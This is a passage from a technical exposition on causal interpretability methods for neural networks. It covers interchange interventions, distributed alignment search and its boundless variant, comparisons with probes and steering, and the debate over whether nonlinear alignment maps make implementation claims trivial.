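Corresponding words also have to occupy the same positions in both inputs. If the source has an extra word, the fifth token in one sentence may correspond to the sixth in the other, and the copied state may belong to the wrong word. Vig and colleagues used only professions that GPT-2 reads as a single token. Geiger, Lu and colleagues filled the gaps in their sentences with a meaningless padding token, so that "every baker" takes up as many positions as "every silly baker". Both solutions restrict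 the test to text that is more regular than usual.

Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, show how to make pairs from natural sentences. Their program changes the gender or number of one noun in a Spanish sentence and uses the sentence's syntax tree to find the other words that must change with it. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The second "el" doesn't change because it belongs to "código". A native speaker checked 100 of the new sentences and judged 73 correct, so more than a quarter of such pairs may contain an error.

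Amini and colleagues compared the hidden states of their pairs but did not copy them. The average change that gender or number made to BERT's hidden states was similar in two collections of natural Spanish text, but quite different in template sentences. A swap that works on templates may therefore not work the same way on ordinary text.

For some properties, no pair of inputs differs only in that property. The Spanish noun "puente" ("bridge") is always masculine, so it has no feminine version to use as a source. Substituting a different, feminine noun would change the meaning along with the gender. Amini and colleagues therefore tested gender only on nouns for people and animals. Even there, the result can be odd, as when "the woman gave birth to 6 babies" becomes "the man gave birth to 6 babies".

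Facts about the world pose the same difficulty, because nobody can give a person a new birth year and keep everything else about them fixed. In the birth-year experiment by Emneby and colleagues, the copied values came from other people, who also differed in name and probably in much else. Similarly, turning a true statement into a false one changes what it says. For properties like these, the result of copying the entire state is hard to interpret, so the researcher has to find a smaller part to copy or use sources that vary widely in everything else.

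### Predicting the answer

The last requirement is a prediction for each pair. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, object that researchers usually get this prediction by writing a complete algorithm for the task before studying the network. This limits the method to tasks for which someone can write such an algorithm. Yet IIA uses only the algorithm's final answer, not its internal steps.

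They propose that the researcher specify only the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. Suppose the base question is a multiple-choice question with options labeled X, C, P and A, and the correct option is the second, C. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the correct option is the fourth, D. If the copied part holds the position of the correct option, the network should now answer A, the fourth label in the base question. If it holds the letter itself, the network should answer D. The researcher does not need to know which option is correct, because the network's own answer to the source question supplies the position.

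On a public benchmark for locating variables in language models, this approach, which pairs prompts at random, matched the standard one when both had the same amount of data and training. Hand-picked pairs are thus less essential than earlier work assumed, at least for learning which part of a state to copy. The researcher still has to decide which prompts are comparable and what a swap should do. For some tasks the shortcut saves little work, because making those decisions requires solving the problem. For example, to test whether a network carries a digit in addition, the researcher has to list the sums with and without the carry.

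Probes require much less, because each training example is a sentence with a label, with no need for a paired sentence or a theory of how the network will answer. A thousand labelled sentences give a probe a thousand training examples, whereas testing every ordered pair of them takes a million interventions, the number that Geiger, Lu and colleagues ran at each site. A researcher can therefore train a probe for the gender of "puente", or for whether a statement is true, without constructing pairs.

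But a probe trained on unpaired text can exploit any feature that correlates with the label. Amini and colleagues trained probes to predict gender from a representation of the whole sentence. When they added the altered version of each sentence to their data, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to around 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the original accuracy had apparently come from other features of the sentences. Well-chosen pairs can therefore improve both probes and interchange interventions.

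## Distributed alignment search: learning which part to copy

Guessing which part of the state to copy is risky. In the P AND Q network, neuron h1 predicts p perfectly, but copying it also changes q. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the results of interventions to learn which part to copy. It starts with a random subspace, copies that subspace between many pairs of inputs, compares the network's outputs with the causal model's predictions, and adjusts the subspace so that they match more closely.

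### Rotate, copy, rotate back

DAS describes the hidden state in new coordinates. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that its rows are mutually perpendicular directions of length one. Multiplying a state by R gives its projection onto each row in turn, and multiplying the result by the transpose Rᵀ restores the original state. R turns the axes without stretching anything or losing any information. For a given number of dimensions k, one intervention has four steps:

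1. Rotate both states: z_b = R h_b and z_s = R h_s.
2. Replace the first k numbers in z_b with the first k numbers in z_s, which gives z'.
3. Rotate back: h' = Rᵀz'.
4. Run the network's remaining layers on h'.

If R leaves the axes where they are, this amounts to copying k neurons. If k is 1, only the first row of R matters. Calling that row d, the steps reduce to

h' = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·d)d

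which is the earlier formula for copying one direction, except that d now comes from training. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of methods for finding directions, use this form throughout because all their properties have two values, such as singular and plural. When a causal model has several variables, DAS gives each one its own block of rotated coordinates, and each block can take its values from a different source input.

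In the P AND Q network we can work out the right rotation by hand. The hidden state is the input (p, q) turned by 20°, so turning it back by 20° gives p as the first coordinate and q as the second. Take (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. Copying the first rotated coordinate changes the base from (0,1) to (1,1), and rotating back gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. The output is

0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = +0.08

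which is "true", as the causal model predicts. Copying neuron h1 between the same two inputs gave −0.26, the wrong answer.

With a larger k, the individual coordinates within the copied subspace have no meaning of their own. Rotating the k directions within the subspace leaves it unchanged, so every copy has the same effect. A 256-dimensional result from DAS is therefore one subspace, not a list of 256 features.

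### Training the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance, and IIA is a poor guide for finding it. IIA counts matching answers, and a very small turn of the axes usually changes none of them, so the score does not show which way to turn. DAS instead minimizes the cross-entropy loss

L(R) = −Σ log P_R(y*), where y* = C(b; V←s)

The sum runs over the training pairs, y* is the causal model's answer after the swap, and P_R(y*) is the probability the network gives to that answer after the copy. A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if this probability is 50%, and 0.11 if it is 90%. Gradient descent works backwards through the network's later layers to find how a small change in each entry of R would affect the loss. It then updates R while the network's weights and the causal model stay frozen, so any effect DAS finds is one the existing weights allow. Because gradient descent can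 settle on a poor solution, Geiger and colleagues ran each search from three random starting points and reported the best.

A lower loss does not always mean a higher IIA. Suppose we treat the toy network's output as the log-odds of "true" and minimize the loss over all 16 pairs. The best direction then lies about 10° away from the direction for p, halfway towards neuron h1. Copying along it from (1,1) into (0,1) gives −0.06, which is "false", so IIA drops from 100% to 94%. The loss is still lower because this pair was only narrowly correct before, while the tilt makes the network more confident on several other pairs, and the loss counts confidence as well as correctness. The choice of loss also matters in language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found that DAS with this loss often moves the output more than copying the whole state does.

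Before DAS, researchers tested groups of neurons one by one. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million groups of 16. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all, at roughly a second each, would take about 19 years, compared with 502 seconds for DAS. This search would also miss anything that lies along a mixture of neurons, as p does in the toy network.

### Equality and entailment

In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained small networks on a puzzle about four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. So the answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. The obvious algorithm checks whether w = x, checks whether y = z, and compares the results. The networks solved the puzzle perfectly, even for objects they had not seen in training.

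In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% with eight dimensions for each of the two equality variables, 97% with two, and 88% with one. Alignments to individual neurons did worse because the information, though fully present, was spread across the neurons. The best alignment found by searching through blocks of neighbouring neurons reached 60%, where chance is about 50%, and replacing the learned directions with the closest individual neurons gave 73%.

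The second experiment reused the 2020 task, in which BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. The causal model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "elms" entails "trees", and one for whether the sentences contain "not". Geiger and colleagues looked for these variables in the state at a special token that BERT uses for its final classification. In layer 9, 256 dimensions for entailment and another 256 for negation again gave an IIA of 100%.

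These were small networks trained for a single task, and a search this flexible might succeed by luck. To check, the researchers ran DAS on frozen networks with random weights, which solved the equality puzzle no better than chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but the IIA began to climb once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The researchers took these results as confirmation that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The rise in IIA also means that a wide layer offers more accidental structure to exploit, so tests on fresh inputs matter more in large models.

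### What a perfect score leaves open

The entailment result seems to show that BERT works out whether one word entails the other and stores the answer. Geiger and colleagues checked this by freezing the first rotation and training a second one within the entailment subspace, using a causal model whose variable was the identity of a single word. Swapping half of the subspace was enough to change that word, with an IIA of 97 to 98%.

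Suppose the first sentence mentions "trees" and the second "plants". All trees are plants, so the answer is "entails". Copying only the second word from another example, where it is "elms", should change the answer to "neutral", since not all trees are elms. If the subspace holds both words, copying part of it can change "plants" to "elms" and leave "trees" in place. If the subspace held only the value "true", no part of it could do this, because the words can't be recovered from "true". The subspace therefore held the two words, which Geiger and colleagues call a "data structure", and not the relation between them. The first search had still scored 100% because copying both words also copies the relation between them.

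In the equality networks, by contrast, a search for the identity of w within the subspace for w = x reached only 50 to 51%. Searching the entire first layer did no better, whereas the same kind of search for a word in BERT's layer 9 reached 93 to 96%. By the first layer, the equality networks had apparently replaced the objects with the result of comparing them, at least as far as a rotation could detect. "Equality variable" is therefore an accurate name for what DAS found, but "entailment variable" is not.

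Better pairs of inputs would not have caught the mistake, because copying both words has the same effect on the answer as copying their relation, whichever sentences one chooses. By contrast, when a probe confuses p with q, some pair of inputs separates them. Distinguishing the words from their relation requires a second, finer causal model, which researchers would have to think of first.

In a more recent case, two subspaces found for different hypotheses may be the same subspace. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose pronouns. Suppose a text calls a technician "they" and then calls a customer "she". When the model next needs a pronoun for the technician, it might use the one stated for the technician ("they"), the most recent one ("she") or the stereotypical one ("he"). In each of six models,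 the researchers found a subspace for each hypothesis, with a best IIA between 60% and 100%. They then froze each rotation and tested it on data designed to separate the hypotheses. The subspace for the most recent pronoun behaved distinctly, but those for the stated and stereotypical pronouns tended to succeed and fail on the same data. Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two behave as one overlapping subspace. Both hypotheses link a pronoun to an occupation, and the two subspaces may share that link.

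A general way to find out what a frozen subspace does is to test it on inputs unlike its training data. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) gives this as a reason for choosing DAS to study how models use category membership, such as a robin being a bird. Another approach is to look at which inputs the swaps fail on. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses DAS to learn a one-dimensional subspace for each true-or-false variable, then links two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answer. Clusters of linked inputs show where the causal model holds. This method returns to the 2020 search for groups of mutually consistent examples.

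### Boundless DAS: learning the size as well

In the original method the researcher still has to choose k. A 4,096-dimensional state allows 4,096 choices, each with its own training run. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made k part of the training and called the result Boundless DAS. Instead of copying a rotated coordinate entirely or not at all, they mix the source and base values. For a single variable whose block starts at the first coordinate, the source's share of coordinate i is approximately

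mᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^((i − b)/β))

where b is the boundary of the block and β controls how gradual the boundary is. With b = 100 and β = 10, the source supplies 99% of coordinate 50, 73% of coordinate 90 and 27% of coordinate 110. Because these shares change smoothly with b, gradient descent can move the boundary. The researchers lower β during training until the boundary is sharp, and for the final test they round each share to 0 or 1.

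They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told it to say yes only if a price lay between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task:

| Variables in the causal model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 90% | about 50% |
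| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 70% | about 60% |
| The two limits, stored as one interval | 72% | about 60% |

The first two hypotheses fit much better. In successful searches, each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the state's dimensions.

The rotations also worked under new conditions. One trained on prices between $5.49 and $8.49 scored 94% on that range and 95% on prices between $2.51 and $5.51. Another still scored 83% when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". These checks matter because luck can produce a respectable score on the original task. In a control using the first layer of a model of the same size with random weights, Boundless DAS reached up to 69% on its training task, about what one gets by always predicting the most common answer (66%), but 0% on the new conditions.

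Boundless DAS can also fail when the subspace it learns takes up a large share of the state. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a language model for the carry in four-digit addition. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but copying them produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% of 64 held-out pairs in one version and 12.5% in the other. These results don't prove that the models have no carry variable. As Wu and colleagues point out, a network may store a variable in a strongly nonlinear form, which no rotation can isolate, or it may use an algorithm that nobody has thought to test. Nonlinear maps would remove the restriction to rotations, but Muratore and Mathis keep to linear maps because a successful alignment through a nonlinear one is weaker evidence.

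### Between a probe and an interchange intervention

Like a linear probe, DAS uses labelled examples to pick out a linear subspace. In Llama-2-7B, a one-dimensional DAS direction has 4,096 weights, the same number as a linear probe's. Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* treats both methods as supervised ways of choosing coordinates. With a probe, its directions become the first coordinates and perpendicular directions supply the rest. One can then copy the first block exactly as in DAS.

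However, a probe's label describes a single input, for instance that its subject is plural, while a DAS label is the answer the network should give after a copy between two inputs. If the later layers ignore a direction, a copy along it leaves the answer unchanged, so the DAS loss stays high on every pair whose answer should change. Training a probe doesn't test whether later layers use the direction it finds. As in other interchange interventions, the value DAS writes comes from a source run.

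These methods therefore differ in what the researcher fits the direction to and where the new value comes from. Ravfogel and colleagues' AlterRep fits its directions to labels and sets the value with a sign and a strength, α. Arora and colleagues also use a probe's weights, but as d in the copying formula, as Emneby and colleagues did in their birth-year test.

The remaining combination fits the direction to outcomes but needs no source run. Trained steering vectors work this way. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that one adds to the hidden state in order to change a model's behaviour. *SALSA* (2026) trains such vectors directly on a speech model's task while the model's weights stay frozen. *ReFT* (2024) starts from the DAS formula and replaces the source's value with a learned function of the current state:

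h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R contains only the k directions, and training adjusts W and b as well as R. The aim is to adapt the model to a task efficiently rather than to explain the model. One can also train a direction with DAS and then steer along it. *What's in a Name?* (2026) does this to control how much a model relies on parts of drug names to infer their meaning.

| | Value chosen or learned | Value copied from a source run |
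|---|---|---|
| **Direction fitted to labels** | AlterRep | Copying along a probe direction |
| **Direction fitted to intervention outcomes** | Trained steering vectors, *ReFT* | DAS |

Adding a third neuron to the toy network shows why the difference between the columns matters. Suppose this neuron is always 0 and the network adds its value to the output. Setting the neuron to 2 makes the network answer "true" to every input, but copying its value from another input never has any effect, because it is 0 there too. *Causal Abstraction* makes the general point that a successful interchange intervention implies some ability to control the network, but being able to control the network does not imply that an interchange intervention would succeed.

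Muratore and Mathis compared chosen values with copied ones in Gemma-2-2B. They trained a subspace for copying jointly with a small controller that turns a requested answer into an edit within that subspace. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time. With the same kind of controller in a frozen DAS subspace of equal size, the rate was 81.7%, slightly below the 83.9% for a subspace made of the directions along which the states vary most. A subspace trained only for copying is therefore not necessarily the best one for writing in chosen values. On an addition task, requests succeeded 63.7% of the time, while copying from the most suitable real prompt succeeded 50.8% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

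### Copying along a confounded probe direction

The upper right cell of the table can reveal a fault that probe accuracy hides. Recall the probe for p that saw only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1). In the rotated coordinates, where the state is simply (p, q), its direction is

u = (1,1)/√2

(in terms of the neurons, about 0.42 of h1 and 0.91 of h2). Now use this direction to copy p from (1,0) into (0,1). The causal model takes p = 1 from the source, keeps q = 1 from the base and predicts "true". The difference between the two states is (1,0) − (0,1) = (1,−1), and its projection onto u is

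(1 × 1 + (−1) × 1)/√2 = 0

The probe direction measures p + q, which is 1 in both inputs, so the copy changes nothing and the output stays at −1.20, which is "false". Over all 16 pairs, copying along u gets 11 predictions right, one fewer than copying nothing.

DAS would use the same pair to correct the direction d. As d turns from u towards the direction for p, the output after the copy rises steadily from −1.20 to +0.08, so gradient descent on this pair turns d that way.

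But DAS needs such a pair in its training data. If it trains only on pairs made from (0,0) and (1,1), which cannot distinguish p from q, the loss has two equally low minima, one 10° from the direction for p and the other 10° from the direction for q. The random starting point then determines whether DAS returns a subspace that mostly carries p or mostly carries q.

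## Which causal claims each method supports

Suppose an edit to the skater sentence makes BERT switch from "is" to "are". A researcher might report that the edit changes the verb, that BERT uses the subject's number, that the edited direction encodes number, or that BERT follows a particular rule for agreement. Evidence for one of these reports can leave a stronger one open. It helps to name them, along with the negative claim that researchers tend to make when an edit does nothing:

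- Control: writing this value here moves the output as predicted.
- Mediation: when the property changes in the input, the network's own response passes through this part.
- Encoding: this part carries the property, and not something that merely goes along with it.
- Implementation: the network carries out a given algorithm.
- Non-use: the network does not use the property.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state both the quantity their claim is about and the quantity their experiment identifies. An experiment identifies a quantity if every explanation that fits the results gives that quantity the same value. Probe accuracy does not identify whether the P AND Q network uses p, because a probe for p would be just as accurate if the network kept its hidden states but based its output only on q.

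In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

The table lists the premises that lead from a positive result to each claim. Each claim also needs the premises above it.

| Premise | Probe-based counterfactual | Copying a fixed part | DAS | Test |
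|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: this particular edit moves the output, and not just any disturbance | Assumes it | Assumes it | Assumes it, and training favours large effects | Random edits of the same size; fresh inputs |
| Mediation: the network produces the written value when the property has the chosen value | Assumes it | Secures it | Secures it | Comparison with real states |
| Mediation: the property is what sets that value | Shows only a correlation | Secures it if the two inputs differ in nothing else | Secures it if the two inputs differ in nothing else | Pairs that differ only in the property |
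| Mediation: later layers treat the edited state like a natural one | Assumes it | Assumes it | Assumes it | Comparison with changing the input itself |
| Encoding: the part carries nothing else that affects the output | Assumes it | Assumes it | Secures it only where the training pairs would expose the extra content | Sources that differ in other properties |
| Implementation: every variable has such a part, and swaps give the algorithm's answers | Does not test it | Tests it through IIA | Tests it through IIA | Swaps of several variables at once; new kinds of input |
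| Implementation: the network does the computing, not the tool that finds the part | Relies on a simple probe | Secures it, since nothing is learned | Relies on allowing only rotations | Networks with random weights |

### Control and mediation

A claim of control is the easiest to establish, because a researcher can compare the edit with edits that should have no effect. The AlterRep experiment used random subspaces and control sentences for this comparison.

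For mediation, the standard of comparison is the network's response when the input itself changes. Take a base input b and a source input s that differ only in the property, and let N now stand for the numerical output. The share of the response that passes through part H is

share = (N(b; H←s) − N(b)) / (N(s) − N(b))

In the P AND Q network, changing p from 0 to 1 while q is 1 raises the output by 1.28, from −1.20 to +0.08. Copying only neuron h1's value from the p = 1 run into the p = 0 run raises the output by 0.94, and copying only h2's value raises it by 0.34. So about 73% of the response passes through h1 and 27% through h2. In a nonlinear network, these shares don't have to add up to 100%.

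A probe-based edit has no such built-in standard. Writing the value 1.5 for p raises the output by 1.92, which is 1.5 times the network's own response to p. The edit demonstrates control over the output, but treating the size of its effect as a measure of mediation would overestimate how much p matters. Interchange interventions avoid this error, though a copied value can still have an inflated effect if it activates a pathway that is dormant in normal runs.

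A part can also be sufficient to change the answer without being necessary for it. For example, a network might store p twice and answer "true" if either copy is on. Switching on one copy when p is false changes the answer, so each copy is sufficient. Neither is necessary, because the answer stays the same if only one copy is switched off when p is true. Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers who have shown only sufficiency often go on to call the part "the mechanism". Running the swap in both directions, as they recommend, would reveal the second copy in this example.

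They also argue that patching alone cannot establish necessity, because necessity is a counterfactual in Pearl's strict sense and concerns what would have happened on one particular run. This seems too strict for claims about activations. The network's program is fully known, so a researcher can repeat the run with the same input and random draws, change one activation and see what happens. The difficulty remains for claims about properties, such as "if the subject had been plural", because the researcher still has to decide which change in the activations amounts to making the subject plural.

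### Encoding

Neuron h1 passes on most of the response to p, but it does not encode p alone, since copying its value also changes q. A part can therefore mediate the response to a variable without encoding only that variable. To infer encoding from mediation, a researcher would also have to assume that the part carries nothing else the output depends on, and this assumption can only be tested against alternatives that someone has thought of.

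*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets three criteria for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Probes address the first criterion, and interventions address the second.

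The third suggests a test that needs no edit. If a direction encodes the subject's number, the network should tend to choose a plural verb on sentences where the direction's value wrongly indicates "plural". Because these errors occur in ordinary runs, the test avoids unnatural states. However, it is only correlational, so it can supplement an intervention but not replace one.

### Three interventions on one property

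In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied three kinds of intervention to the same property, whether an answer given to a language model is correct. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that pairs correct answers with common misconceptions. Across 11 models, probes had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one.

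The first intervention steered the model along the probe direction while it wrote its answer. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with steering towards "incorrect" and 52% with equally strong steering towards "correct". Steering along random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the probe direction gives control over the error rate, but it does not show how much of the model's ordinary behaviour depends on that direction, or how many dimensions are involved.

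In the second test, Cho and colleagues removed the correctness direction from the states of five models, and AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. They conclude that the subspace is necessary for detection. This result shows what a probe can read, but not whether the models need the subspace to produce their answers. It also does not show how many dimensions the subspace has, because removing a single direction can be enough to make every linear probe fail on a two-valued property.

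To estimate the number of dimensions, the researchers used DAS with subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions. They swapped the subspace values between correct and incorrect examples and scored whether the predicted correctness flipped. The best size was between one and five dimensions in all five models, and 32 dimensions did worse in four of them. Cho and colleagues regard this as the only one of the three results that limits the number of dimensions. It shows that five dimensions are enough for the measured effect, but it is weaker evidence that the other dimensions play no part, because a larger subspace is also harder to train.

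None of the three establishes that the direction encodes correctness in general. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset with a different format. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, along a direction almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one (cosine 0.08). The TruthfulQA direction may encode something narrower, such as whether an answer is a popular misconception. Steering can't rule this out, because the researchers measured its effect on TruthfulQA questions too. Training on several datasets at once gave much better transfer in the instruction-tuned models, so a more general direction may exist, but testing whether the models use it would require separate interventions.

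### Properties that resist a clean test

In the skater sentence, the hidden verb is outside the relative clause, and any rewording that puts it inside changes something else too. AlterRep can still write "inside" into the state. An interchange intervention needs a source sentence whose hidden verb is inside a clause, such as "The skater that the officers love is happy" with "love" hidden instead of "is". But "love" is plural, so the copied state may carry "plural" as well as "inside", and either would make BERT switch to "are".

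A better source is "The pilot that the guard loves is happy", with "loves" hidden. All its nouns and verbs are singular. If the copied part carries only "inside", BERT should switch to "are" to agree with "officers" in the base sentence. If it carries number, BERT should stay with "is". A switch to "are" would therefore be good evidence that the part carries clause membership, but "is" would be ambiguous, because a copy with no effect also gives "is".

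Mediation is harder to establish for clause membership with either method, because it requires a comparison with the network's response when only clause membership changes, and no edit to the input changes that alone. AlterRep's results support the claim that BERT uses clause boundaries, but they give no natural measure of how strongly it relies on them.

#### Country and continent

When one property entails another, some combinations never occur. Every city in Japan is in Asia, so no input has the country "Japan" and the continent "Europe". These missing combinations rule out the validation probes that Canby and colleagues recommend, which need examples where the two properties vary independently. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that if sentiment and topic always change together, a method that learns from their variation cannot tell them apart.

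Suppose a researcher copies part of a network's state for Tokyo into its run on Paris, and the network now places Paris in Japan. If the causal model says that the network works out the continent from the country, the network should now also place Paris in Asia. If the causal model says that the network looks up the country and continent separately from the city, it should still place Paris in Europe. A change to Asia would not show which causal model is correct, because the copied part may have carried both facts.

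After each swap, the researcher can ask about both the country and the continent, and can train DAS to find a part that changes the country to Japan but leaves the continent as Europe. If the swap works on new cities, the network stores the two facts at least partly separately at that layer and does not rely on the copied part to answer questions about the continent. If DAS finds no such part, the network may derive one fact from the other, or the search may have failed. Swapping between cities on the same continent, such as Paris and Rome, shows whether a part carries the country as well as the continent. The reverse test, changing the continent but not the country, is possible only for the few countries that span two continents, such as Turkey, where Edirne is in Europe and Ankara is in Asia.

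#### Quantities with many values

When a quantity is graded, researchers can test whether the output moves by the right amount, as well as whether it moves. Probe-based edits seem well suited to this because they can write any value, but values between two real states may not mean anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite evidence that some language models store the days of the week around a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, Monday and Thursday are about 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22% of the way from the centre to the circle. No day has a state there, so an edit that lands at this point might fail even in a network that uses the day. An interchange intervention that copies both coordinates in the circle's plane from another input avoids this problem, because each copied value belongs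 to a real day.

When a task has only two possible answers, interchange interventions may not show which variable a part of the model carries. Suppose a model judges whether a price is above a limit. A part might carry the price, the yes-or-no result, or the margin by which the price exceeds the limit. A researcher copies the part's activations from a source input with a price of $5 and a limit of $4 into a base input with a price of $3 and a limit of $6. If the part carries the price, the model now compares $5 with $6 and answers "no". If it carries either the result or the margin of +$1, the model answers "yes", so the answer cannot distinguish between these two. To tell them apart, the researcher needs a task whose answer depends on how far the price is above the limit.

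### Implementation depends on the map

The general theory of causal abstraction allows other reversible functions in place of the rotation in DAS, and Sutter and colleagues call any such function an alignment map. If the map can be complicated enough, a perfect IIA no longer provides much evidence about the network.

An implausible hypothesis about the P AND Q network illustrates this. The hypothesis is that the network computes a variable X, which is true when p and q differ, and answers "true" when q is true and X is false. This algorithm computes AND correctly, but the network's hidden state is only a rotated copy of p and q, and nothing in the network computes X before the final threshold. With the best possible rotation, swapping X still gives the predicted answer on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs, compared with 12 when nothing is copied.

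Now allow a map that exchanges two of the network's four states. Written as (p, q), these are (0,1) and (1,1). After the exchange, the first coordinate equals X on every input. To copy X from (0,0) into (0,1):

1. The map turns the base (0,1) into (1,1) and leaves the source (0,0) unchanged.
2. The copy replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's 0, which gives (0,1).
3. The inverse map turns (0,1) into (1,1).
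4. The network outputs +0.08, or "true", as the algorithm predicts.

All 16 swaps work, so IIA is 100%, even though the map, rather than the network, computed X. Every patched state is also one the network produces on a real input, so a check for unnatural states would find nothing wrong.

#### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the map at each layer can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five assumptions:

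- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Different inputs always give different hidden states, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

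These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

The proof builds a suitable map layer by layer. Because each hidden state determines the input, the map can compute any variable of the algorithm and store it in a separate coordinate. Swapping these coordinates creates only countably many combinations that no input produces, while uncountably many hidden states lead to each answer. The map can therefore assign every new combination to an unused state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, it contains a lookup table for the results of the interventions. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited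 data.

#### What the maps learned in practice

Their experiments show that gradient descent can often find a map that fits. They repeated the four-object equality puzzle from the original DAS experiments, using reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps. The fit for the equality variables became much worse in the third layer with rotations but was nearly perfect in every layer with the nonlinear maps, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. On networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA above 80%.

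In a related puzzle with six objects, the answer is "true" if the middle two objects match and either the first two or the last two also match. One algorithm checks the middle pair once, while the other combines it separately with each outer pair. With rotations, the first algorithm had higher IIA, especially in later layers. With nonlinear maps, both had almost perfect IIA.

The researchers also tested four Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two largest models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Nonlinear maps still reached 100% IIA on random versions of all four models. The theorem does not cover these cases, since it assumes the network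 solves the task.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. The IIA for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, which makes rotations look more trustworthy. However, Sutter and colleagues note that this IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task itself.

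Testing the map on names absent from its training data distinguished the trained model from the random one. The researchers could find no map that worked on these names for the random model, while for the trained model the nonlinear map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. New examples of the same kind are a weaker test. In the equality puzzle, the test inputs were new because the objects were random vectors, but the map still did well on random networks.

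#### Stating the assumption

Sutter and colleagues conclude that an implementation claim means little without an assumption about how networks encode information. They suggest restricting the map to linear functions if a researcher has reason to think the encoding is linear. Otherwise, the researcher has to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about probe complexity and never settled it.

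In their defence of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues make the assumption part of the definition. A network implements an algorithm relative to a stated class of maps, such as rotations. They accept that if the class includes every map, then under mild conditions "every neural network implements every algorithm". They would still call this implementation, in a weak sense, because the map lets researchers control the network in the algorithm's terms, but then implementation means little more than systematic control.

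They also require a good explanation to predict behaviour on new cases. If a child solves the equality puzzle with shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, the child should also solve it with shapes and arrows. A map that works only as a lookup table supports no such prediction. They cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

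Part of their reply is weaker than it looks. They argue that the maps in the theorem are contrived because even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. In the equality puzzle, that was true for only one of the three algorithms, the one that stores the first object. For the other two, and for most of the language models, the reversible networks reached nearly perfect IIA.

The case for linear maps is also partly empirical. Later layers can easily read linearly encoded information, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Even the weekdays, which are encoded in a circle, fit this pattern because the circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. But Geiger and colleagues also describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the sequence in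 the vector's length, which no rotation can separate. A defensible implementation claim therefore specifies the class of maps, the kind of inputs and the new conditions under which the predictions held.

### Non-use and the weakness of null results

A researcher needs only one edit that works to establish control, but non-use means that no edit would work at any layer, along any direction, with any natural value, or on any relevant input. Nobody can try them all, so an edit that does nothing is weak evidence for non-use.

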